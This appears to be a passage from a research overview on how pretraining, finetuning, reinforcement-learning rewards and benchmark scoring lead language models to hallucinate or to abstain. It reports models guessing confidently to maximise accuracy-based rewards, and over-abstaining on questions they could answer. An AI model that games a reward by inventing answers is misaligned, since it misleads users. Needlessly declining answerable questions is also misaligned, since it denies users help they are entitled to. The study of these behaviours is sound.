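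As a language model learns, it may stop falling back on a constant prediction for unknown people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on made-up biographies. At first, the models learned only the optimal constant, which was how common each birthplace or employer was overall. As soon as they began to learn facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people who were not in the training data. Invented facts therefore appeared at the same time as real knowledge, which is consistent with what Ivgi and colleagues saw during pretraining.

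Even in a much simpler setting, models differ in whether they settle on one output. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave 17 pretrained models random pairs of tokens and had each model repeatedly add its most probable next token, using only the last two tokens as input. In eight models, a large share of the starting pairs led to one token, often a line break, that then repeated forever. A nine-token prompt was enough to change this pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

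A developer can try to make a classifier's constant output a safe one. A language model has no single output to set, but its first few words strongly shape the rest. "Know" is a likely continuation of "I don't", so training may only need to make the model start with "I don't".

### Newer models

Repetition returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature. In one family, the smallest model looped in 76% of responses and the largest in 37%. Another small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Both results fit the earlier finding that weaker and more uncertain models repeat themselves more. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the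 researchers call temperature a "stopgap" because smaller models still wrote much longer responses than the larger model they had learned from.

Such visible failures still occurred in 2026. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that were impossible or involved invented components. Two reasoning models from the Chinese company MiniMax sometimes used up their whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered.

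The results on invented names have changed more. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 21 instruction-tuned models released between 2023 and 2025 about terms and names that don't exist. The hallucination rate, which they defined as the share of all questions on which a model didn't abstain, was 7.3% for a small Llama 3.1 model and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Many of these models abstained often, which no model in the 2024 test on invented names did. The comparison is loose because the 2024 test used base models and unfinished lists, and because some of the most cautious newer models also abstained more on things that do exist.

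The effect of size is also no longer as simple. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. When asked for the date of an invented event or work, the 14-billion version failed to abstain 10% of the time and the 32-billion version 33% of the time. Llama 3 also did worse at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion on most types of question.

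Invented names may now be an easier test for models than obscure real ones. *HalluHard* (2026) found that models abstained more often on made-up artworks and research papers than on real but little-known ones. One suggested reason is that real items leave a few traces in the training data, so a guess about them is more likely to be right.

### Refusals before finetuning

Base models do sometimes decline a request, though because it is harmful rather than too hard for them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests.

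These refusals might come from ChatGPT conversations in the pretraining text, but one of the three models, LLaMA 1, was trained on data from before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. When the researchers strengthened its internal pattern for refusing, its replies often said that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Because the requests were harmful, these replies don't show that the model recognized a gap in its knowledge, even though they resemble abstaining.

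Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a newer model, the base version of Olmo 3, whose training data is public. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, they report that it refused 56.3% of unsafe requests and 5.5% of safe ones. The training data contains documents with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", so the model had examples of refusals to learn from before any finetuning.

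It is less clear how much finetuning adds. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests, compared with 99% after supervised finetuning. Removing the base model's internal pattern for refusing from the chat model barely changed its refusals, while removing the chat model's own pattern nearly eliminated them. Kissane and colleagues had transferred patterns from chat models to base models, which made the base models refuse. Both results make sense if pretraining supplies the refusal responses and finetuning builds a new, stronger trigger for them.

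Responses counted as refusals can also reflect incompetence rather than caution. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a base model could hardly write Hausa, a West African language. It refused every harmful prompt in Hausa, but a judge model rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality.

These tests all measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they don't show what it does when it doesn't know the answer. A base model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon can still invent a list of manga by an artist who never existed. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since the refusal tests set up a conversation with an assistant, whereas a numbered list makes "I don't know" an unlikely continuation. A model learns from pretraining how to decline and to do so when a request is harmful, but it may still need finetuning to do the same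 when it cannot answer a question.

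## Finetuning on "I don't know": the TriviaQA and MMLU experiments

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested whether finetuning can set what a language model outputs when it lacks the knowledge to answer. They finetuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, several times, changing only the target responses. When the finetuned models were given new questions beyond their knowledge, their outputs resembled the targets they had been trained on for other such questions.

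### Scoring how unfamiliar a question is

The researchers first had to find out what the model didn't know. For each question, they gave the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question, and used how badly it did as the question's unfamiliarity score.

For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct letter. A question counted as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, a probability below about 70%. For TriviaQA, the model answered each question 12 times, and the score was the number of wrong answers. A question with more than six wrong answers counted as unfamiliar.

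Both scores measure error, which is not quite the same as ignorance. A model that gives the same wrong answer 12 times gets the same score as one that gives 12 different wrong answers, although only the varied answers look like guesses. The cut-offs also class some partly known questions as unfamiliar, such as a trivia question the model gets right five times out of 12.

### The blind guess

During finetuning, a model can easily lower its loss on a familiar question, because pretraining has already linked the question to its answer. An unfamiliar question has no such link, so the model would have to memorize the target. It can lower its loss more cheaply by learning which responses usually go with unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call the best response of this kind an intelligent "blind guess":

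P_unf = the P that minimizes Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar finetuning examples.

Here P assigns a probability to every possible response, sᵢ is the target for example i, and L is the loss. Like the formula for the optimal constant solution, this one doesn't include the inputs, but it sums over only the unfamiliar examples. A pretrained model can already distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, at least roughly, so it can learn a separate response for the unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues hypothesized that models learn the blind guess during finetuning and fall back on it when a new question is unfamiliar.

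In supervised finetuning, the blind guess is the mix of targets among the unfamiliar examples. If those targets are all "I don't know", so is the blind guess. If they are all true answers, the blind guess is a spread of the kinds of names, places and dates that such questions call for, and a sample from it looks like an answer but is usually wrong.

### MMLU: a fallback of B or C

For MMLU, the researchers made two finetuning datasets, each with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. In one, the targets were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the familiar questions had evenly spread targets, but half of the unfamiliar questions had the target B and half had C.

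On familiar test questions, both models gave the correct letter the highest probability. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on even targets moved towards 25% for each letter, while the other moved towards 50% each for B and C. The researchers plotted the test questions separately by correct letter, so an excess of Bs and Cs among the correct answers can't explain the result.

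The experiment also helps distinguish the blind guess from the ordinary optimal constant. Across the uneven dataset, B and C each made up 37.5% of the targets, and A and D 12.5% each. A model that fell back on the labels of the whole dataset would have approached those proportions, but this one approached half B and half C. On an unfamiliar example, splitting the probability evenly between B and C gives a training loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), compared with ln 4 (about 1.39) for giving each letter 25%.

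The result is useful because the fallback, answering B or C when the model doesn't know the answer, was arbitrary. Nobody would want it in an assistant, and it has nothing to do with caution or honesty, so the model must have learned it from the finetuning targets.

### TriviaQA: which questions get the label

On TriviaQA, the researchers finetuned three models:

- one on the true answer to every question,
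- one on the true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones, and
- one on just as many "I don't know" targets, placed without regard to familiarity.

As test questions became less familiar, the model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers, while the model trained to respond "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions did so more often. The model with scattered labels gave a mixture of answers and "I don't know" that did not vary with how familiar the question was.

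The comparison with scattered labels shows that the targeted labels did more than make "I don't know" more likely everywhere. A general increase could make the phrase the most likely response to hard questions, where no single answer has a high probability, but then scattering the same number of labels should have worked about as well. Suppose 40% of the examples have the label. If these are all unfamiliar questions, the model can lower its loss by producing the phrase for unfamiliar questions and not for the others. If the labels are scattered, 40% of familiar and 40% of unfamiliar questions have them, so familiarity doesn't help predict the label, and training gives the model no basis for connecting the phrase with its own lack of knowledge.

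In the same paper, models finetuned with reinforcement learning, and reward models trained to score answers, also moved towards their blind guesses.

### What these experiments leave open

Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same collections as the finetuning questions, to separate the effect of missing knowledge from that of unfamiliar kinds of task. Their results therefore show how a model finetuned on trivia responds to trivia it doesn't know, but not how it would respond to a broken computer program or a legal contract. The researchers note that models tend to produce nonsense when a prompt is unlike their finetuning data, which is a different failure from a plausible false answer.

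The design also leaves some doubt about whether the model learned to detect its own ignorance or to recognize questions that look hard. The two are difficult to separate because models tend to find the same questions hard. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) sorted questions from five collections by whether each of three small models had answered them correctly, then gave both groups to GPT-3.5. In 13 of 15 comparisons, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions the small model had got wrong. A model that had only learned to recognize hard-looking trivia could do well on a TriviaQA test and fail on a new subject, where hard questions look different.

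Another gap is that the blind guess describes a model with no relevant knowledge, while many real questions are partly familiar. Kang and colleagues say these cases need a more detailed account.

### Finetuning on new facts

If the hypothesis is right, ordinary finetuning data can do harm even when every answer in it is true, because true answers to questions the model can't answer teach it to give specific answers without the knowledge behind them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this effect on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using simple questions about facts from the database Wikidata.

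They sorted the questions much more strictly than Kang and colleagues did. The pretrained model made 170 attempts at each question, spread over ten prompts with different solved examples. A question counted as unknown only if every attempt failed, as happened with 36% of them. The researchers then finetuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions.

The model learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the dataset made almost no difference to its accuracy on new questions. With 50 passes it learned them all and did worse on the test. Gekhman and colleagues summed up the relation in a formula fitted to all their runs:

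accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u,

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the dataset. If half of a dataset is unknown, learning all of that half should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. In the run with that mix, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Much of the damage was to facts that the model had known before. After finetuning on unknown facts alone, the model answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. It also got worse at types of question that were not in the finetuning data. For example, learning the locations of places it didn't know could lead it to give wrong answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned a general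 behaviour of answering without knowledge, as the blind-guess hypothesis predicts.

Some wrong answers may come from the model repeating newly learned facts where they don't apply, rather than from a general habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Sun and colleagues, who found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

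### The price in correct answers

Gekhman and colleagues also took the dataset in which half the examples were unknown and changed the target answers for those examples to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Further training no longer reduced this accuracy, which was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the data.

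Accuracy on the questions a model answers doesn't account for the correct answers it loses by abstaining. The relabelled model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is 36 correct answers per 100 questions, seven fewer than the ordinary model, but wrong answers fell from 57 to 22.

The trade-off was worse with one version of Zhang and colleagues' method. They had the pretrained model answer each training question once, and if the answer was wrong, they replaced the target with an expression such as "It is not known". The table applies the same calculation to their results for LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. ParaRel is a collection of factual questions, and half of its subjects appeared in finetuning. The last column shows how many points a wrong answer must lose for relabelling to be worthwhile, if a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining scores 0.

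| Test questions | Ordinary finetuning: right / wrong (%) | With relabelling: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts, PaLM 2-S | 43.0 / 57.0 | 36.3 / 22.4 / 41.3 | 0.19 |
| ParaRel, subjects in finetuning, LLaMA 7B | 63.7 / 36.3 | 37.9 / 6.2 / 55.9 | 0.86 |
| ParaRel, other subjects, LLaMA 7B | 43.4 / 56.6 | 19.5 / 8.6 / 71.9 | 0.50 |
| MMLU, subjects in finetuning, LLaMA 7B | 33.3 / 66.8 | 4.4 / 5.1 / 90.4 | 0.47 |

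In every row, relabelling improves the score if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. But it also loses many correct answers, including, on the ParaRel subjects used in finetuning, about two fifths of those that ordinary finetuning produced.

Much of this probably happened because the questions were sorted before finetuning. At that point, LLaMA 7B got 37.8% of them right. Ordinary finetuning raised this to 63.7%, perhaps by helping the model use what it already knew. The model finetuned on the relabelled data got 37.9% right, almost the same as the pretrained model whose mistakes had decided the labels. The smaller and larger models in the study also ended up close to their original accuracy. So a developer who sorts questions with a pretrained model may teach it to abstain on questions it could have answered after ordinary finetuning.

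Luck also affects the labels. LLaMA 7B got 26.8% of the MMLU questions right before finetuning, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With only one attempt per question, many of the answers it "knew" were lucky guesses, and about three quarters of the examples would have taught it to abstain. After finetuning, it abstained on 90% of the test questions. The downside was much smaller in the Wikidata experiment, which may be because that experiment used 170 attempts per question, though the model and the questions were also different.

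The cut-off for relabelling also implies a judgement about how bad mistakes are. Kang and colleagues relabelled a trivia question if the model got it wrong in more than half of its attempts. Under the threshold rule for abstaining, this suits a task in which a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If mistakes are worse than that, the developer should relabel more questions. Changing the cut-off after finetuning means training the model again.

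### Keeping the answer and adding a doubt

In the main version of *R-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues kept the true answer as the target for every question, then added "I am sure" if the pretrained model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. Users can still see an answer when the model is unsure, and developers can set a cut-off on the model's confidence after training.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using average precision, which is high when the right answers rank first by confidence. On MMLU subjects included in the finetuning data, LLaMA 13B scored 68.9 with their method and 51.9 with ordinary finetuning. But on ParaRel subjects outside the finetuning data, LLaMA 7B scored 74.6 with their method and 78.1 with ordinary finetuning. Their method also keeps the true answers to unknown questions in the training data,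 which exposes the model to the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found, though making only one pass through the data should limit it.

Zhang and colleagues call abstaining a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. As evidence, they gave the models questions with no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. LLaMA 7B declined 96.6% of these after *R-Tuning* and 18.4% after ordinary finetuning. But this test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that always declined would score 100%. The version with replaced targets declined 97.7%, and it also abstained on most ordinary questions.

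### Removing or marking single claims

Relabelling a whole answer as "I don't know" suits trivia but not long responses. A model's biography of someone may get the profession and country right but the date of birth wrong, and replacing it all with "I don't know" would discard the correct facts too. Two later methods work on parts of a response instead.

In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), Wu, Ni and colleagues presented UNIT, a method that starts from long responses written by people. A program splits each response into claims and estimates how uncertain the pretrained model is about each one. For each word or part of a word in a claim, it takes the model's most likely alternatives. It divides the combined probability of those that mean the same as the original by the combined probability of those that either mean the same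 or contradict it. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of these ratios.

For example, suppose that after "Paris has a population of" a model assigns 30% probability to wordings that mean two million, 50% to other numbers and 20% to unrelated continuations. The ratio is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. If the ratio is 1 for the rest of the claim, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The calculation leaves out the unrelated continuations because they reflect uncertainty about phrasing rather than about the fact.

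The quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty counted as unfamiliar. One version of UNIT removed these claims and had another language model rewrite what was left. Wu and colleagues then finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, two open models, on the shortened responses and had them write about people and about things with no Wikipedia page. The share of true claims rose in all 16 combinations of model and finetuning data. With one full dataset, the share rose from 50% to 71% in Llama's biographies and from 50% to 54% in Qwen's.

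Llama's responses became less informative. A judge model, told to ignore whether claims were true, compared each response with one from a reference model. In the same test, Llama's informativeness score fell from 15.6 to 10.0, where 50 would mean its responses were as informative as the reference model's. Llama's score fell in every combination, while Qwen's sometimes rose. Part of the loss may come from the fixed cut-off, which removes a quarter of the claims however much the model knows.

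These results qualify the advice to stop training early. Gekhman and colleagues saw no harm from unknown facts after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but Wu and colleagues made only three passes, and unfamiliar claims still made the models less truthful. Long responses contain many more facts per example, which may explain the difference.

The other version of UNIT left the responses intact and added a list of the uncertain claims at the end. The finetuned models learned to produce these lists, but the lists were poor at catching errors. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that a model listed and the share of true claims it left out, so listing claims at random would score 50%. The models scored 49% to 55%. When the lists were scored against the uncertainty measure instead, the models reached 57% to 72%. The finetuning had taught them to list uncertain claims, as intended,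 but uncertainty was a weak guide to falsehood. Even the best cut-off on the measure rarely scored above 65% at separating true claims from false ones.

Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, used correctness instead. The pretrained model answers each finetuning question, and a larger model with access to the right answer checks each part of the response. The facts in a biography don't depend on each other, so the method deletes only the wrong ones. In mathematics, medicine and programming, later steps depend on earlier ones, so it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". Finetuning on these edited responses teaches the model to give only the parts of an answer it could already get right.

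A developer can adjust how cautious the model is by sampling several responses to each question and choosing which one to build the target from. A less accurate response yields a shorter target and a more cautious model, but finetuning on the worst responses could leave a model that produces almost nothing correct.

At a cautious setting, 87% of the pieces in Llama 3 70B's responses were correct, averaged over the four fields, compared with 51% after ordinary finetuning. Franzmeyer and colleagues also measured completeness, the number of correct pieces as a share of those needed for a full response. It averaged 25%, about half the figure for ordinary finetuning, so the model left out much that it could have got right.

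The HALT experiment included a control with the same purpose as the scattered labels in the TriviaQA experiment. The control cut the ends off responses at random until they were as short as the HALT targets. If brevity alone made a model more accurate, this should have worked as well as HALT, but in most cases HALT achieved a better balance of correctness and completeness. The test questions came from the same four collections as the finetuning data, so this result has the same main limitation as the TriviaQA experiment.

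Another variant kept the doubtful pieces and marked them "Uncertain". The unmarked pieces were about as accurate as under the standard method, and the full responses were about as complete as after ordinary finetuning. Readers who can check a doubtful step themselves may prefer seeing it marked to having it left out.

### Borderline questions

Finetuning causes over-abstention partly because a training step that makes "I don't know" more likely on one question changes weights that the model also uses for others. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) estimated this side effect from gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. Training on an example helps the model abstain where it should if the example's gradient points the same way as the average gradient for abstaining on unknown questions. If the gradient also points the same way as the average for abstaining on known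 questions, the example causes over-abstention too. *GRAIT* counts an "I don't know" example more heavily in training the more its gradient's similarity to the first average exceeds its similarity to the second.

Suppose one example has an alignment of 5 with unknown questions and 4 with known ones, and another has 3 and 0. The first teaches abstention more strongly, but does so for known questions almost as much as for unknown ones. The second gets more weight because its effect is limited to unknown questions. Zhu and colleagues report fewer hallucinations and better overall results than with earlier relabelling methods.

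An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, looked for the source of the problem in questions near the border of a model's knowledge. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal numbers whether it would answer a question correctly. The probe did little better than chance on questions close to its dividing line. Labels based on the model's answers are also unreliable there, because a lucky guess or a badly formatted answer can decide them. An and colleagues therefore kept only the 25% of questions farthest from the line and used "I don't know" as the target answer for those on the unknown side.

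They scored each model out of 100 for both answering the questions it had known and abstaining on the rest. On TriviaQA, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 with this method and 75.0 with the replacement version of *R-Tuning*. When they trained it on the 25% of questions nearest to the line instead, it scored 73.2. So training on borderline questions does harm, but the differences are modest. A simpler filter, which kept only questions the model got right in all of ten attempts or wrong in all ten, scored 76.2, achieving nearly half of the gain over *R-Tuning*.

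Dropping borderline questions from the finetuning data may make a model less able to answer such questions. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, which did not involve abstaining, a model finetuned only on the facts it knew best got 60% of less certain facts right. A model finetuned on less certain facts got 70% of them right and did about as well on the best-known ones. Practice on less certain facts seems to help a model retrieve them.

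No filter removed the trade-off entirely. When An and colleagues kept the size of the finetuning set fixed and raised the share of examples with real answers, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The placement of the "I don't know" labels teaches a model which questions to abstain on, and the number of labels affects how readily it abstains.

An and colleagues also tested their TriviaQA-trained models on other collections, which the original TriviaQA experiment had not done. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, they compared finetuned versions of Llama 3 8B with the original model, which was only instructed to abstain when unsure. On the score for abstaining on unknown questions, the original got 56, *R-Tuning* 78 and the new method 78. On the score for answering known ones, the original did best with 61, compared with 47 for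 *R-Tuning* and 54 for the new method. The tendency to abstain carried over to the new questions, but the models applied it less accurately. *R-Tuning*'s loss on known questions cancelled its gain on unknown ones, so its combined score was the same as the original model's.

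## Reinforcement learning: rewarding abstention over guessing

In supervised finetuning, the developer has to decide in advance which questions should have "I don't know" as their target. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets how many points a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention earn. Nobody has to sort the questions first, because a model that keeps losing points on questions it can't answer will move towards responses that score better. But training can reinforce only responses that the model already produces, so the model has to abstain occasionally before it can learn to do so more often.

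### One changed number, two defaults

Kang and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B, using the same two question collections as in their supervised experiments. For MMLU they added a fifth option, E, which meant abstaining, and for TriviaQA the model could answer "I don't know". They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in the other.

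If the model knows nothing about an MMLU question, a blind guess among the four options is right a quarter of the time and scores on average

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75.

This is better than losing 3 points for abstaining, but worse than 0. TriviaQA has no list of options, so a blind guess is almost always wrong. A guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 3 = −2.95 on average, which is slightly better than −3. If abstaining loses as many points as a mistake, a model scores better by guessing even when it is almost certain to be wrong.

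The trained models' behaviour matched this arithmetic. On familiar questions, both versions favoured the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed at random more often, while the model that lost nothing abstained more often. The blind guess copies the targets of the unfamiliar examples in supervised finetuning, but in reinforcement learning it is the response with the highest average reward on those examples. The developer could therefore change the default by changing only the score for abstaining.

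The reward for abstaining also affects questions the model partly knows. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. Under the threshold rule, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 60%. If abstaining also loses 3 points, the threshold falls to zero.

### The scorer has a default too

A program can grade a trivia answer by comparing it with a list of accepted answers, but a biography has no such list. Kang and colleagues used FActScore, a program that looks up the claims in a response and counts the true and false ones. They gave 2 points for each true claim and subtracted 3 for each false one. FActScore was too slow and expensive to grade every response during reinforcement learning, so they used it to train a reward model, a language model that predicts the score.

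The reward model also has gaps in its knowledge, and it gives a default prediction for facts it can't judge. The researchers showed this by training reward models to predict 1 for a right answer to an MMLU or TriviaQA question and 0 for a wrong one. In the training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were right. When all the training answers to unfamiliar questions were right, the reward model's predictions for new unfamiliar questions moved towards 1, even for wrong answers, and when those training answers were all wrong, its predictions moved towards 0.

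Kang and colleagues expected reward model scores that are too high to do more harm than scores that are too low. Suppose a correct fact in a biography earns 2 points, a false one loses 3, and the model has a 40% chance of getting a birthplace right. Including the birthplace is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1 point on average, so the model should leave it out. But a reward model that treats unknown facts as 80% likely to be true by default will score the birthplace at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = +1 point, and training will push the model to invent more birthplaces. Scores that are too low only teach the model to leave out some facts it would have gotten right.

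They therefore built what they call a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to claims it can't evaluate. They had Llama 2 7B write responses, scored these with FActScore, and used them to train a reward model also based on Llama 2 7B. Because the two models had the same gaps in knowledge, claims that were unfamiliar to the reward model were usually wrong, so the unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on responses that GPT-3.5 wrote to the same prompts. Those responses may include correct facts that Llama 2 hasn't learned, which would teach the reward model to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. In tests, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the scores of unfamiliar responses, and the conservative one did not.

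The table shows the average share of facts that were true in the responses of the finished models.

| Task | Supervised finetuning | Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Film and book plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The two reinforcement-learning models stated about the same number of true facts, so the one trained with the conservative reward model did better because it stated fewer false ones. One prompt asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show. The supervised model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called the show a series of short films featuring puppets, which gets the format wrong but contains much less false information.

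The comparison has two weaknesses. FActScore both supplied the training scores and measured the results, so some of the gain may come from learning which false claims FActScore misses. The conservative reward model was also trained on responses much like those it later scored, since Llama 2 generated both. This could have made it more accurate in general, as well as more cautious about unfamiliar facts.

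### Why accuracy rewards guessing

In the Llama 2 experiment, the researchers chose a reward that encouraged guessing. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the AI industry has accidentally done much the same through its benchmarks. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10. Judging by its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair response containing hallucinations.

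When only right answers earn points, a guess never scores less than an abstention. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and algorithms and to decide which models to release. A technique that replaces wrong answers with abstentions will usually replace a few right ones too, so the model's accuracy falls and it appears to have got worse. According to Kalai and colleagues, this is why hallucinations persist even though researchers know many ways to reduce them.

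The main example from Kalai and colleagues uses SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many right answers with few wrong ones, and the benchmark separately counts questions that a model doesn't attempt. But people often quote only the accuracy. In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's 2025 models.

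| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The older o4-mini answers 24% of questions correctly, against 22% for the newer model, but it also answers 75% incorrectly, against 26%. If a correct answer earned one point, a penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would give the newer model the higher score.

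o4-mini's lead over the newer model came from guessing more, not knowing more. Kalai and colleagues reran the test for their 2026 paper, where they call the newer model GPT-5-mini. With ordinary prompts, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the prompt told the models never to abstain and to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. With ordinary prompts, it attempted 36.8% of the questions and got about 43% of those right. When instructed to guess, it attempted nearly all the rest. The share of all questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points and the share it got wrong rose by 55.9, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right.

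The 2026 paper also tested whether the choice of scoring changes how worthwhile a safeguard looks. The researchers had four leading models, including Grok 4, answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With ordinary prompts, this lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, but its average score with a one-point penalty for each mistake rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

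The researchers then stated the scoring in the prompt, and the safeguard helped at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, however, they changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. That result therefore shows that a second attempt can improve a guess, not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem will not disappear as models learn more and search the web, because some questions have no answer anyone can find and searches sometimes fail. When a search fails, scoring by accuracy still rewards a guess. They also would not rely on new benchmarks for hallucination. Several already exist, but a good result on one matters little if the model falls behind on the dozens of tests that developers advertise.

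Choosing the size of the penalty is harder. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, so no single penalty suits both. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring in each question, as some school exams do. A model could then guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. If the penalty isn't stated, only a model that is always right can be best for every purpose.

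They concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model might do well under open rubrics and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained also ignores the difference between a small error and a dangerous one, and leaves no category for hedged answers such as "probably 1912, but check".

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that benchmark scoring shapes how models behave. OpenAI acknowledges in a post on its website that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and neither paper measures how much a change in benchmark scoring affects the models developers later build. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA's questions when nearly all leading benchmarks rewarded guessing, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. Experiments that change the training reward itself give more direct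 evidence.

### The hallucination tax

Many developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics and programming, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Tülu 3 abstained less often after this kind of training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models this way on about 40,000 competition problems. Every question came with an instruction to respond "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases, and most of the models hardly ever abstained afterwards.

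In one test problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model must find the erased number from the average of the rest. In the original problem the numbers start at 1, but the researchers removed this detail. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

To remedy this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They made these by having OpenAI's o3-mini delete a necessary detail or make it vague. A response of "I don't know" scored 1 on the unanswerable problems and 0 on the answerable ones. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after ordinary training and after training that included the unanswerable problems.

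| Model | School word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The smallest model barely changed. On four of the five sets of answerable problems, no model lost more than 5 percentage points of accuracy. On the fifth, a set of 40 competition problems, the models lost 3 to 10 points.

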